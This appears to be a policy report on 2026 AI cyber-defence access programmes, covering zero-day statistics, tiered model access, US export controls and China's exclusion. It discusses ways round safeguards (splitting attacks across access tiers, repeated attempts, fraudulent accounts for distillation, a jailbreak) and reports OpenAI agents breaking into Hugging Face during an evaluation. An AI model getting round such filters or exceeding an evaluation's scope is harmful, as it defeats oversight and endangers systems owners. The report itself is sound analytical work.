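| By the day of publication (zero-days) | 1.2% | −0.8 points | 1.4% | −0.9 points |

An asterisk marks a change too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The starting rates differ because the comparison with large non-Chinese firms goes back to January 2024. The share of flaws that became zero-days fell by about 70 per cent in one comparison and 60 per cent in the other, which looks like a major defensive success.

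The number of attacked flaws did not fall with the share. Both before and after the launch, the partners published about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers were already using or went on to use within three months. If attackers use 14 of 1,000 published flaws, the share is 1.4 per cent. If the firms publish 2,190 flaws and attackers still use 14, the share drops to 0.64 per cent. That would produce 0.76 points of the 0.92-point fall Mosk estimated, with no attack prevented. The partners' raw monthly average rose about fourfold, from 29 flaws to 116, and a rise that large would have cut the share by 1.05 points, more than Mosk estimated.

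The same test against the large non-Chinese firms leaves slightly more room for a real effect. Disclosures at those firms rose by about two thirds, which by itself would cut a three-month rate of 1.89 per cent to 1.13 per cent. That accounts for 0.76 points of the estimated 1.24-point fall. The remaining half a point is about the size of the estimate's standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

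Scanning also distorts the zero-day share. Companies often learn of a zero-day because somebody catches an attack in progress, whereas a flaw that a model finds by reading code is, almost by definition, not discovered that way. Adding thousands of scanned flaws therefore lowers the zero-day share even if attackers carry on as before. Mosk attributes the lower share to "dilution" and describes the decline as suggestive rather than established.

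His count of attacks is also imprecise, so he can rule out a doubling of attacks on the partners' products but not a moderate rise or fall. The count covers flaws published up to May, only two months after the launch, and the partners together have only about four zero-days a month. Most of the zero-days that attackers used in 2026 were probably ready before Glasswing began. If early access prevents attacks, the number of zero-days should fall later.

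The comparison with China is weakest here. In Mosk's sample, only eight flaws in Chinese products were attacked within three months of publication, compared with 59 in the partners' products. Investigators also notice attacks on Chinese products much later, a median of 175 days after publication versus the day of publication for the partners.

The study does support a more modest claim, that the extra disclosures did not set off a wave of attacks. Researchers published working exploit code for about the same share of the partners' new flaws as before, so the supply of exploits grew by about two thirds. A standard scoring system rated the new flaws as dangerous as the old ones. Yet attackers did not exploit more flaws. Mosk attributes this to attackers having limited time and choosing the flaws that gain them the most. If so, attacks may have stayed level only because attackers lack a model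 like Mythos, which would do much of the work that now limits them.

### Two attacked flaws out of 300

VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity tracked 300 flaws credited to Anthropic or Glasswing and found in September that attackers had used two of them, The Hacker News reported. One was in Ghost, a publishing system for websites, and the other in Rejetto HTTP File Server, a file-sharing program. He listed 180 of the 300 as high or critical in severity, so the number of attacks is not low simply because the flaws were minor.

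Two cases are too few to show that these flaws are safer than others. Any true rate between about 0.1 and 2.4 per cent could plausibly produce two attacks in 300. The ordinary rate falls within that range however one measures it. Google's researchers saw attackers use 0.23 per cent of the flaws published in 2026. In VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), Garrity found that 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with any AI tool were under attack, or 1.3 per cent, close to his rate for all flaws.

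His list also differs in scope from Mosk's study. VulnCheck built it by searching CVE records for Anthropic's name, but the organisations that issue CVE numbers each have their own way of crediting discoveries. A partner that uses Mythos to fix its own product need not mention Anthropic. The list includes flaws that Anthropic's researchers found with earlier models. In April, 28 of the 40 credited flaws were in the Firefox browser, and only one of the 40 records mentioned Glasswing.

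### Faster attacks on published flaws

Outside the partners' products, attacks increased in 2026. Google recorded 141 flaws under attack from January to August, or about 18 a month, compared with 127 in all of 2025, or about 11 a month. Zero-days grew from 8 a month to 11, but Google's researchers think most of the growth came from flaws that were already public. They suspect attackers use AI to study a patch or an announcement and work back to the flaw. Help Net Security gives the example of a flaw that an AI research agent found in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers was using it within four days of publication, and five more within seven.

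Estimates of how much faster attackers have become differ widely. VulnCheck put the median time from publication to the first known attack at 80 days in the first half of 2026, down from 120 in 2025. But it also found that about 200 flaws were attacked within 31 days of publication, almost the same number as in earlier years. Tom's Hardware's *AI shrinks zero-day exploit time from a year to a single day* (2026) reports that a website called the Zero Day Clock puts the average at just over a day.

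The two figures probably differ because they include different flaws. VulnCheck includes old flaws that attackers first used in 2026, some of them more than four years after publication. The Clock appears to group flaws by the year they became public. A flaw published in June 2026 and first attacked in 2027 cannot yet be in its data, so attacks on the latest year's flaws will always seem to come quickly. One would expect such incomplete records to show that no flaw from 2026 stays unused for more than six weeks, as the Clock claims.

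Attacks had also begun to speed up before Mythos. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) cites a finding by the security firm Rapid7 that the median time between a flaw's publication and its addition to CISA's list of exploited flaws fell from 8.5 days to 5 during 2025. In the break-ins that Rapid7 investigated, attackers got in through software flaws in 25 per cent of cases and through valid accounts without multi-factor authentication in 44 per cent.

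AI may also shorten the time a flaw stays secret before publication. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes an open-source developer whose AI agents found an exploitable flaw before the public patch came out, even though he knew only roughly what it was about. Private disclosure assumes that a hint is not enough to find the flaw. If it is, maintainers' discussions of a fix become a risk.

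### Fixes that nobody has installed

Mosk could see when a vendor released a fix but not when its customers installed it. Installation seems to be getting slower. The Costa Rica News' *AI Cuts the Time to Detect and Exploit Digital Vulnerabilities* cites Verizon's annual study of data breaches, in which the median time organisations took to finish installing a patch rose from 32 days to 43. An attacker who needs a week to build an exploit for a published flaw would then have about five weeks while at least half of those organisations were still exposed. Early access leads to more published flaws, which gives such an attacker more to choose from, though attackers have so far not exploited most of them.

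Attackers sometimes try to exploit flaws before a patch is released. In October 2026 a researcher using AI took a week to find a set of critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind a large share of the world's websites. The code had been vulnerable for more than ten years. A cloud provider detected an attempt to exploit the flaws on 17 October, four days before PHP's developers released the fix.

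All these counts also depend on somebody noticing an attack and reporting it. A government saving exploits for a war has good reason not to use them in peacetime, so they appear in no catalogue. When Microsoft or Cisco fixes an old flaw, the fix may make one of these exploits useless without anyone outside that government knowing. Mosk's figures can't show how often this has happened, though a state planning a first strike would care more about losing exploits than about the monthly number of attacks.

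## Daybreak: verified access for companies, allies and Ukraine

Glasswing left out most of the organisations that install fixes late, such as small utilities, hospitals and local governments. OpenAI has tried to reach more of them. Its programme admits anyone who passes checks on identity and purpose, so its size depends more on how many defenders apply and pass than on a list the company draws up.

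### OpenAI's programme from February to September

OpenAI began a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, then its strongest model for cyber tasks. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) notes that the request "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from a maintainer repairing a program or an intruder who has copied somebody else's code. A filter that checks only the request must allow both or block both. OpenAI therefore reduced blocks for users who proved their identity, and let security teams ask to join an invitation-only group with more permissive models. It also offered $10 million in credits to teams with a record of fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure.

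A week after Anthropic launched Glasswing, OpenAI said it would expand the pilot to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that no company should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and that access should depend on objective criteria and increasingly automatic checks. The same announcement introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse fewer security requests and to analyse compiled programs without their source code. Only vetted vendors, organisations and researchers could use it, so even this broad programme was selective at its highest tier. OpenAI also courted governments early. UNN's *OpenAI presented a new AI-based cyber tool to the US government*, citing Axios, describes a closed demonstration for about fifty officials in Washington and briefings for the Five Eyes, the intelligence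 alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

By May there were three levels of access. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares them on a known flaw in React, a software library behind many websites. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write a working exploit and offered to help detect vulnerable versions. With Trusted Access, it wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to try it on, but refused to run the exploit against a named live address. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive version, built a tool for attacking live targets and used it to break into a test service.

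The refusal at the middle level gives less protection than it appears to, because the user already has the exploit as a file and can run it by hand. The model refuses only to scan for targets and collect the results. That still matters against a criminal who wants to attack thousands of machines, but much less against a state agency with its own staff.

OpenAI named the wider effort Daybreak in May, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Expands Daybreak With GPT-5.5-Cyber to Help Defenders Patch Security Flaws* (2026). In August, OpenAI split access into two tiers. Its *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) recommends Daybreak Blue for most defenders. Blue gives them general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol without the outer filters that screen security requests, though the model itself still refuses some requests. Daybreak Red adds GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained for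 work such as building exploits.

On OpenAI's own set of advanced requests, which include bypassing logins and chaining exploits together, GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5 per cent for ordinary users and 2.0 per cent under Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber complied with 95.0 per cent. The test measures how often a model responds, not whether its answers work. The two models are much closer in skill. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better on one test of turning known flaws into exploits, and GPT-5.6 Sol did better on a harder one under the standard limits. The main benefit of Red is fewer refusals, so a Blue user who found a way round them would have most of what Red offers.

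OpenAI committed more money to the programme in September, when *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and technical support for essential services around the world. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak* reports that about 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces use Daybreak, and describes a much smaller, earlier trial. In that trial, after attacks on American water systems, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in credits and help from its staff, and the teams fixed flaws without interrupting the water supply.

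Part of the $1 billion, like Glasswing's credits, is OpenAI's own product, which cannot supply everything a utility lacks. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) points out that many operators also need more people who understand the physical equipment. Anthropic seems to agree. Anthropic (2026) conceded on 8 October that its efforts had not yet reduced cyber risk enough, and began sending engineers to work on site with infrastructure operators.

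### Separating defence from attack inside one model

Anthropic had run its own small verification scheme since April, for security teams whose work its weaker models kept blocking. On 6 October it merged this scheme with Glasswing into an enlarged Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that its public models block most cyber work because it is dual-use. The programme loosens those blocks in three steps.

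Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page sets out the checks for applicants. Individuals can apply only for Defense Access, which covers work such as analysing malware and confirming that a flaw is real. They show a government photo ID, may have to take a live selfie, and should hear back within two days. Red Team Access covers authorised break-in tests and is open only to organisations, with at most 75 users each. An in-house team must provide evidence such as a security audit and professional certificates, and the organisation must run background checks. Specialized Access, for testing systems such as power grids and flight software, is limited to 25 users.

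To see whether the tiers worked, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 on CyScenarioBench, ten challenges that require a model to plan and carry out an attack in several stages. The model tried each challenge five times with each tier's safeguards. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) gives the counts, and ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) adds the success rate without safeguards.

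| Access | Trials blocked | Trials completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | 50 of 50, at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense | 46 of 50 | 4 |
| Red Team | 0 of 50 | 34 (68%) |
| No safeguards | None | 67.6% |

The filters can evidently recognise a whole attack as it unfolds. A Defense user got through an attack about one time in eight as often as a Red Team user did. But all four trials that escaped the filters succeeded, and fifty trials are few. Treating them as independent, the true rate of success under Defense Access could plausibly lie anywhere between 2 and 19 per cent. A patient attacker could also try again. If each attempt had an 8 per cent chance, ten attempts would succeed at least once with probability

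1 − 0.92¹⁰ ≈ 0.57

However, each failure would leave evidence. Anthropic requires most members to let it keep their data to look for misuse, and a user whose attacks keep triggering the filter is easy to notice.

The test doesn't measure how often Defense Access blocks legitimate work. A filter that blocked every request would score better on it, and Anthropic warns members to expect some blocks on permitted work. The benchmark also doesn't cover users who split up an attack. They could confirm a flaw under Defense Access, which the rules permit, and build the rest with an open-weight model that has no filters.

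Under Red Team Access the model performed as it does without safeguards. Help Net Security notes that Anthropic still blocks the most harmful actions in that tier, such as deploying ransomware, but none of the fifty trials triggered those blocks. An authorised penetration test uses the same commands as a criminal attack, and the model cannot see whether the system's owner has given permission. Anthropic therefore relies on checks of the people and their employers, and on their promise to test only systems they have authority over.

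### Agencies in Europe and NATO

These checks give a few American companies a say in which foreign governments are well defended. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described these companies in June as a new centre of power in the security business. The US government also has a say in who gets Anthropic's highest tier of access, so a European firm that tests power grids needs a review that includes the US government to get it.

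OpenAI has quickly signed up allies. Digital Today reported that South Korea and Japan had joined GTAC, OpenAI's access scheme for governments, and quoted OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, as saying that members always get the latest models. In Europe, OpenAI has given its cyber models to ENISA and to the national agencies of France, Germany and Poland. It has also supplied the NATO Communications and Information Agency, which runs the alliance's networks. NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) a month, but OpenAI has published no comparable figures on how many flaws the alliance found or fixed.

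Results are available for two of these users. ENISA found four flaws in software that EU institutions use, and fixes for all four are public. In November, ENISA and CERT-EU, the EU institutions' incident response team, reported on a review of 27 software projects. The maintainers assessed 88 possible flaws and confirmed 95 per cent, or about 84, as real. The reviewers used models from several developers, so the results can't be credited to OpenAI alone. The confirmation rate, like the similar figure for Mythos Preview in May, doesn't show how serious the flaws were or how many have a fix.

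The Polish case comes closer to showing that early access stopped attacks. CERT Polska, the national response team, used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in RouterOS, the software that runs routers made by the Latvian company MikroTik. Its researchers directed the work and tested each finding on real devices. MikroTik then released fixes, and CERT Polska confirmed that they stopped attacks it had already observed. This account comes from OpenAI, and six flaws in one product are a small sample, but it reports an effect on attacks as well as a number of flaws found. As with repairs to the Linux kernel, the fixes also reach rivals, in this case owners of MikroTik routers in Russia.

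### Ukraine

On 23 September OpenAI offered Daybreak to Ukraine's government to defend civilian infrastructure. The Ministry of Digital Transformation is the partner, and its teams receive tools to find flaws and to write and test fixes. *'Ukraine is already on the front line'* (Stan, 2026) cites a BBC report that the access is free and includes GPT-5.6 Sol. Ukraine's response team handled nearly 6,000 incidents in 2025, including attacks on hospitals, power companies and telecoms.

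The Insider's *OpenAI бесплатно передаст Украине ИИ-систему киберзащиты Daybreak* adds that Ukraine's version of the model has looser limits than the public one. This matches the Blue tier. None of the accounts mentions GPT-5.6-Cyber, the model that complies with nearly every advanced request.

OpenAI's help is probably useful to Ukraine but not decisive. In Mediafax's *OpenAI oferă Ucrainei un sistem de apărare împotriva atacurilor cibernetice*, Jamie MacColl, a cyber researcher at the Royal United Services Institute in London, said that Ukraine already had AI tools from Google and other rivals of OpenAI. He also thought that Western technology firms help Ukraine partly out of altruism and partly because an active war yields valuable data.

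Press coverage of the offer mentions no official Russian response, but Anthropic had earlier reported that hackers linked to Russia used its Claude agents against Ukraine. According to The Insider, they copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts and stole a software kit for a military drone's computer vision. Anthropic bars Russian companies from using its models.

Russia couldn't verify that only civilian defenders benefit. It can see the announcement, the name of the ministry and, later, any fixes that vendors publish, but not who logs in or what they ask. If a Ukrainian team finds a flaw in a power-grid controller, Russia can't tell whether the team reports it to the manufacturer or passes it to military intelligence, which could use it against the same type of controller in Russia. OpenAI monitors use and could notice some diversion, but someone could still carry a finding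 out on paper, and Moscow has little reason to trust an American company's assurance. It also knows that OpenAI's approved users elsewhere include defence organisations and NATO.

Even if everyone were completely honest, helping Ukrainian civilians would be hard to separate from helping the army. Soldiers use the same electricity and often the same telephone networks as civilians, so securing a power company helps both. It is easier to tell whether the model's help is defensive. Under Blue, the model helps find and fix vulnerabilities and mostly refuses to attack, and an outside auditor with access to OpenAI's logs could check whether that is true.

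Publishing a hash of every finding, as Anthropic does for open-source flaws, would let Russia confirm later which flaws Ukraine had reported and when, but it would not reveal flaws that Ukraine had kept secret. That uncertainty matters little during a war, since Russia is attacking Ukrainian networks anyway. Between states at peace, it could lead one side to see the other's repairs as preparation for an attack.

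### Breadth against leakage

Each new member lets defenders cover systems that Glasswing never reached, and adds a place where access can go astray. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each organisation has a 0.1 per cent chance per year of letting its access fall into the wrong hands. The chance of at least one leak among n organisations is

1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

That comes to 18 per cent for Glasswing's roughly 200 members and 86 per cent for Daybreak's 2,000. The real chance per member is unknown, and it is probably higher for a small water company than for Microsoft. A programme as broad as OpenAI's should therefore plan for some misuse.

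A stolen login is a smaller loss than a stolen model, because the model stays on the developer's servers and the developer can cut off the account. Both companies have focused on making logins harder to steal. OpenAI has required individual Daybreak users to have a physical security key since September. Anthropic makes Defense members replace their access keys every seven days, but will not require logins that resist phishing (password theft through fake messages) until 15 December. Identity checks are weaker against an intelligence service, which can supply a real person with a real passport and a company with a plausible history.

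GPT-5.6-Cyber found more than 400 flaws in the kernel of one popular operating system that could give an intruder greater control of a machine, and OpenAI was still working on disclosure and repair when it announced them in August. Anyone who copied the list would still have it after losing access to the model. OpenAI also acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry risks from misalignment, meaning that the model may act against its operator's wishes. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. OpenAI says GPT-5.6-Cyber was not involved, but it now advises customers to keep such models away from live systems and the open internet.

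The benefit of broad access also depends on how soon open-weight models can do the same work. Once they can, attackers no longer need to steal an account, and shutting out a utility has only deprived it of months to prepare. Leaked access does the most harm for skills that open models still lack, chiefly building exploits, and both companies give few users access to those. Finding and repairing flaws is safer to share widely because those skills spread soonest anyway.

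Some of the weakest defenders may benefit from these models without having direct access to them. OpenAI is placing Daybreak's models inside more than 35 security products and services run by its partners. Anthropic lets approved firms do security work for clients, who receive finished reports but not the model's raw output. One vetted firm could then protect dozens of small utilities, much as a 2025 proposal for differential access suggested, but it would also hold information about the unrepaired flaws in all of their systems.

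## China's exclusion from the American models and its response

A small power company in Poland or Ukraine may be able to use the strongest American models through its government or an approved security firm, but one in China cannot. Anthropic did not offer its models in China, and in September 2025 it barred companies under Chinese control, wherever they are based. A Chinese software maker is not allowed to use even the public version of Claude to check its own code.

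Some Chinese users get around their exclusion from American models. Infosecurity Magazine's *How AI Is Transforming China's Nation-State Hacking Operations* reports that Anthropic claimed in February 2026 that three Chinese AI laboratories had sent Claude millions of queries through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, mentions a Chinese-speaking group that used Claude to find several zero-days in a major security product. Anthropic identified two of the group's operators as undergraduates at a university in Hunan. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude*, military researchers used Claude to write 16 tools for suppressing air defences in Taiwan.

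A laboratory or a spy agency can get around the ban by running thousands of false accounts, which a hospital or a water company probably won't do. The ban therefore keeps out law-abiding defenders more reliably than determined attackers. It works better for Mythos, which Anthropic has given to few organisations, than for models that anyone can sign up for.

### The export directive of June 2026

The US government added its own restriction on 12 June, when the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic had just released both. Fable 5 was a public model with strong limits on cyber work, and Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some of those limits lifted for Glasswing members. The rule applied inside and outside the United States, including to Anthropic's foreign employees.

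Anthropic could not screen out foreigners at short notice, so it switched off both models for every customer. The order was meant to keep the models from hostile governments, but it also cut off allies and Americans. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, reported that even parts of the National Security Agency (NSA) lost access. The NSA intercepts foreign communications, breaks into foreign networks and protects the government's most sensitive systems.

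The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objects that the letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. Anthropic says the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, and that this turned up a few minor, already known flaws that public models such as GPT-5.5 could also find. If that is right, the government treated a routine repair request as an attack, an easy mistake with a dual-use model. But only Anthropic has described the evidence publicly, and it had a commercial interest in defending its product.

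The legal basis was new. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown published on Mondaq, identifies two grounds. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the Commerce Department require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

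Mayer Brown doubted that these powers extended that far. Earlier rules had covered a model's weights (its parameters), but not the model. The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software from abroad is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give it authority over such remote access, which would be unnecessary if the department already had that authority. The lawyers accepted that the fear of foreign military intelligence had a factual basis, but found no precedent for a licence rule covering all foreigners worldwide. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

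On 26 June the US government exempted "certain trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign staff from the rule on Mythos 5. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies got the model back, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). On 30 June the government withdrew the controls altogether, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

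*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in return to look for and fix security risks, work with officials on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence rule. OpenAI had meanwhile limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch" and wanted the European Union to depend less on American AI.

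The order and its withdrawal changed little for Chinese defenders, because Anthropic had already shut them out. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick as writing that exports of the two models no longer need a licence. The withdrawal shifted responsibility for the exclusion to Anthropic, whose own rules are now the main barrier. Anthropic could change those rules, although Washington would probably step in if it did.

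### The same model at the NSA

China's view of its exclusion depends on whether American spies have the model that Chinese defenders cannot use. There is good evidence that they do. In April, Axios's *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) cited two sources who said the NSA was using Mythos Preview, one of whom said other parts of the Defense Department were too. Reuters said in *National Security Agency is using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports* (2026) that it could not immediately verify this. But DiMolfetta's later account of the NSA losing Mythos 5 only makes sense if the agency had it.

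The "blacklist" was the Pentagon's response to Anthropic's refusal to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. The department declared the company a supply-chain risk, but its own spy agency still used the model.

Two days after its report on the NSA, Axios reported in *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) that CISA, the civilian agency responsible for helping American companies and utilities defend themselves, did not have the model. The NSA, which has both offensive and defensive duties, therefore got Mythos before the main civilian defender. TechRepublic's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* describes the NSA as testing its own systems first and Microsoft's next.

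Reports that the NSA uses Mythos to attack are weaker, because they all go back to one Financial Times article. According to TechSpot's summary, *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA*, about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA to adapt the model, and a person close to the arrangement said it would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China and Iran. Nobody quoted could say whether the agency had used it in a live operation. The NSA would neither confirm nor deny the report, and Anthropic did not comment. Accounts of the article also disagree, with TechSpot saying the NSA uses Mythos for offensive operations and TechRepublic saying it is only exploring the idea.

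On this evidence, the NSA had Mythos and was probably considering how to use it in attacks. A Chinese official planning for the worst would not wait for better proof. Anthropic's assurance that it gives Mythos to defenders first can do little to reassure Beijing when one of the first users is the agency most likely to break into Chinese networks.

### "One-way transparency"

Zhou Hongyi made this complaint publicly in late June, while the American export order was still in force. He founded 360 Security Technology, one of China's best-known security companies, and sits on the country's highest political advisory body. At a conference in Beijing, he warned that China would face "one-way transparency" if American organisations could scan software and vital systems with tools like Mythos and Chinese companies could not. Americans would see the weak points in the systems China runs on, while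 the Chinese would not see them or know which ones the Americans had found.

Zhou responded by presenting two systems named after a classic martial-arts novel. Tulongfeng, which he called China's version of Mythos, searches for flaws, and Yitianzhen automates defence. NDTV Profit, citing Reuters, reports that he described such AI as a national strategic asset, useful both for attacking and for protecting infrastructure, and said it "cannot be held only by others". He also said that 360 would do more than copy the American approach, which he described as relying on the strongest models, computing power and chips. *Chinese Tech Giants and Academic Institutions Mobilize Against AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026), an article on a trade site, reports that he compared Mythos to an atomic weapon. On 30 June John Ratcliffe, the CIA director, made a similar comparison about the most advanced AI models.

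360 claims that Tulongfeng found 3,432 flaws and that Chinese authorities verified 105 of them. Reuters could not check either number. 360's figures do not include how many flaws the authorities examined, so Tulongfeng's accuracy could be anywhere from about 3 per cent, if they examined all of them, to 100 per cent, if they examined only 105. The count also covers only finding flaws, while Mythos's clearest lead was in exploiting them. Zhou sells security products, so he had an incentive to present Tulongfeng as a match for Mythos.

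His complaint is partly fair. Mosk's comparison suggests that Chinese firms disclosed fewer flaws because they lacked American models, though they still receive the fixes to shared software such as Linux. They also have capable models of their own. Eoyang, in *Does Mythos change cyber risk on Chinese hardware?*, counts Z.ai's GLM-5.2 among the models that can find previously unknown flaws. Chinese defenders are worst off with software that only they use, because no Glasswing partner has reason to repair it.

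In September, Chen Yixin raised similar fears with more authority, as head of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. Writing in the journal of the country's internet regulator, he described Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. He warned that some countries and organisations could now quickly find large numbers of flaws, link them into attack paths and carry out complex break-ins automatically, putting China's critical infrastructure at serious risk. He did not claim that anyone had used either model against China.

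Chen listed six AI dangers, including cyber attack, and put threats to China's political and ideological security first. He also complained about American technology controls and "closed-source ecosystems". He called AI an "international public good" but did not mention China's own cyber operations. Martin notes that Western governments had voiced similar fears about AI and cyber attacks. The Five Eyes had warned in June that frontier models could change cyber operations within months.

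In the reported remarks, neither man asked Washington for access to Mythos or threatened to act before the Americans could. Both described a capability and the danger it posed, but neither claimed to know that an attack was coming, and Zhou proposed building a Chinese equivalent. This is somewhat reassuring, because the lagging side in Schelling's account strikes only when it thinks waiting is worse. But public speeches are a poor guide to what a government would do in a crisis.

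### Why Washington keeps the models from China

American officials have strong reasons to doubt that a Chinese company would use Mythos only for defence. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Chinese state hackers have spent years seeking long-term, hidden access to government and infrastructure networks in the United States, Japan and Taiwan, and many experts believe they are preparing to disrupt essential services in a war. The American Hospital Association's *Joint Cybersecurity Advisory* (2026) passed on to hospitals an August 2026 government advisory about a China-linked group targeting military and critical infrastructure. Martin also cites leaked documents that appear to describe a Chinese state-backed platform for rehearsing attacks on neighbouring countries' infrastructure. Beijing routinely denies such operations.

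Chinese law makes the problem worse. Eoyang, a former Pentagon official for cyber policy, points out that China requires flaws to be reported to the government first. If a Chinese bank used Mythos to find a flaw in an American database, it or the vendor might have to tell the state before a fix existed. The state could then pass the zero-day to its hackers, even if everyone at the bank only wanted the flaw repaired. Zhou's own description of these tools as useful for attack adds to the worry.

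A Chinese official could reply that American defenders also share software with the NSA, which carries out attacks, and that Anthropic has engineers there. The cases differ because Anthropic normally sends flaws to the people who maintain the code. But the NSA has used Mythos on systems beyond its own, and outsiders cannot see what the agency does with every flaw it finds.

A spy agency also has a less comfortable reason to favour exclusion. An NSA official once told Eoyang how painful it is to find, the night before an operation, that the target has patched the flaw the agency planned to use. Giving Chinese defenders a better tool for finding flaws would make this happen more often. None of the reports shows that this influenced American policy, but it would be natural for Beijing to suspect that it did.

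The other main worry is that access helps Chinese companies copy American models. They can do this by distillation, which means sending a strong model many questions and training a weaker model to give similar answers. Toner (2026) told the US Senate Judiciary Committee that distillation is not inherently sinister. Google makes its fast Gemini Flash models by distilling its larger ones, and academics often use the technique.

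In April a White House memo accused entities based mainly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models without permission by distilling them, according to PC Gamer, and the Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander". On 8 September the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused six companies by name: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies claimed that these companies had extracted billions of tokens over millions of exchanges with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, MeriTalk reports. They thought the Chinese government was likely aware, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

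The accused include the makers of GLM-5.2, V4-Pro and Kimi K3, the models whose lag AISI had measured. The figures measure how much the companies took, not how much their models improved as a result. The American developers that reported copying compete with these companies, which is a reason to want evidence from outside the industry.

Distillation can copy only the skills that appear in a model's answers. Fable 5 and other public models refuse most exploit work, so their answers teach little about it. Mythos answers such requests, but few accounts can reach it. Keeping Mythos from China therefore protects the skill that Chinese models still lack. The same reasoning supports guarding every account, though, since a copier could learn as much through a stolen American account as through a legitimate Chinese one. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that Washington's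 earlier plan against distillation would deter Chinese laboratories.

### Whether exclusion lengthened the window

Chinese developers seem to have taken longer than usual to match Mythos. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, from December 2026, estimates that across dozens of tests the best Chinese models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier. With that lag, a Chinese match for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, would have come in late October, but in December 80,000 Hours still expected one "within months".

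This delay is weak evidence that exclusion worked. The lag is an average across skills, and the hardest cyber skills already seemed slower to copy. Chinese laboratories also have far fewer chips. The United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China and has restricted sales of advanced chips to it since 2022. This shortage would have delayed a Chinese equivalent of Mythos even if Anthropic had welcomed Chinese customers.

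It is just as hard to show that exclusion sped up China's work. When Zhou announced Tulongfeng, about eleven weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos, the system already had thousands of claimed findings, so work on it probably began before April or drew heavily on existing models. Dakota Cary, a China specialist at the security firm SentinelOne, told Infosecurity Magazine that China had spent a decade building up its hacking talent and infrastructure. The June agreements between Chinese universities and companies such as Huawei, Alibaba and the security firm QiAnXin look more like a response to Mythos, but they are promises to train people and share tools, and results may take years.

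Access could also have sped China up, because a Chinese partner in Glasswing could have used its legitimate account to distil the model's exploit work. Exclusion may therefore have given China a stronger motive to build its own Mythos while removing the easiest way to do it, and nobody yet knows which effect was larger.

AISI could keep testing new Chinese models separately on finding flaws and on exploiting them. If the gap in exploitation narrowed much faster than the gap in skills that nobody has tried to restrict, such as mathematics, that would suggest a special effort. If American developers shut down the false accounts and the six accused companies then slowed down relative to other Chinese laboratories, that would suggest copying had mattered. Budgets and hiring records would help show whether Chinese companies expanded their work on flaw-finding only after April 2026. None of this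 evidence would reveal a secret model held by an intelligence agency.

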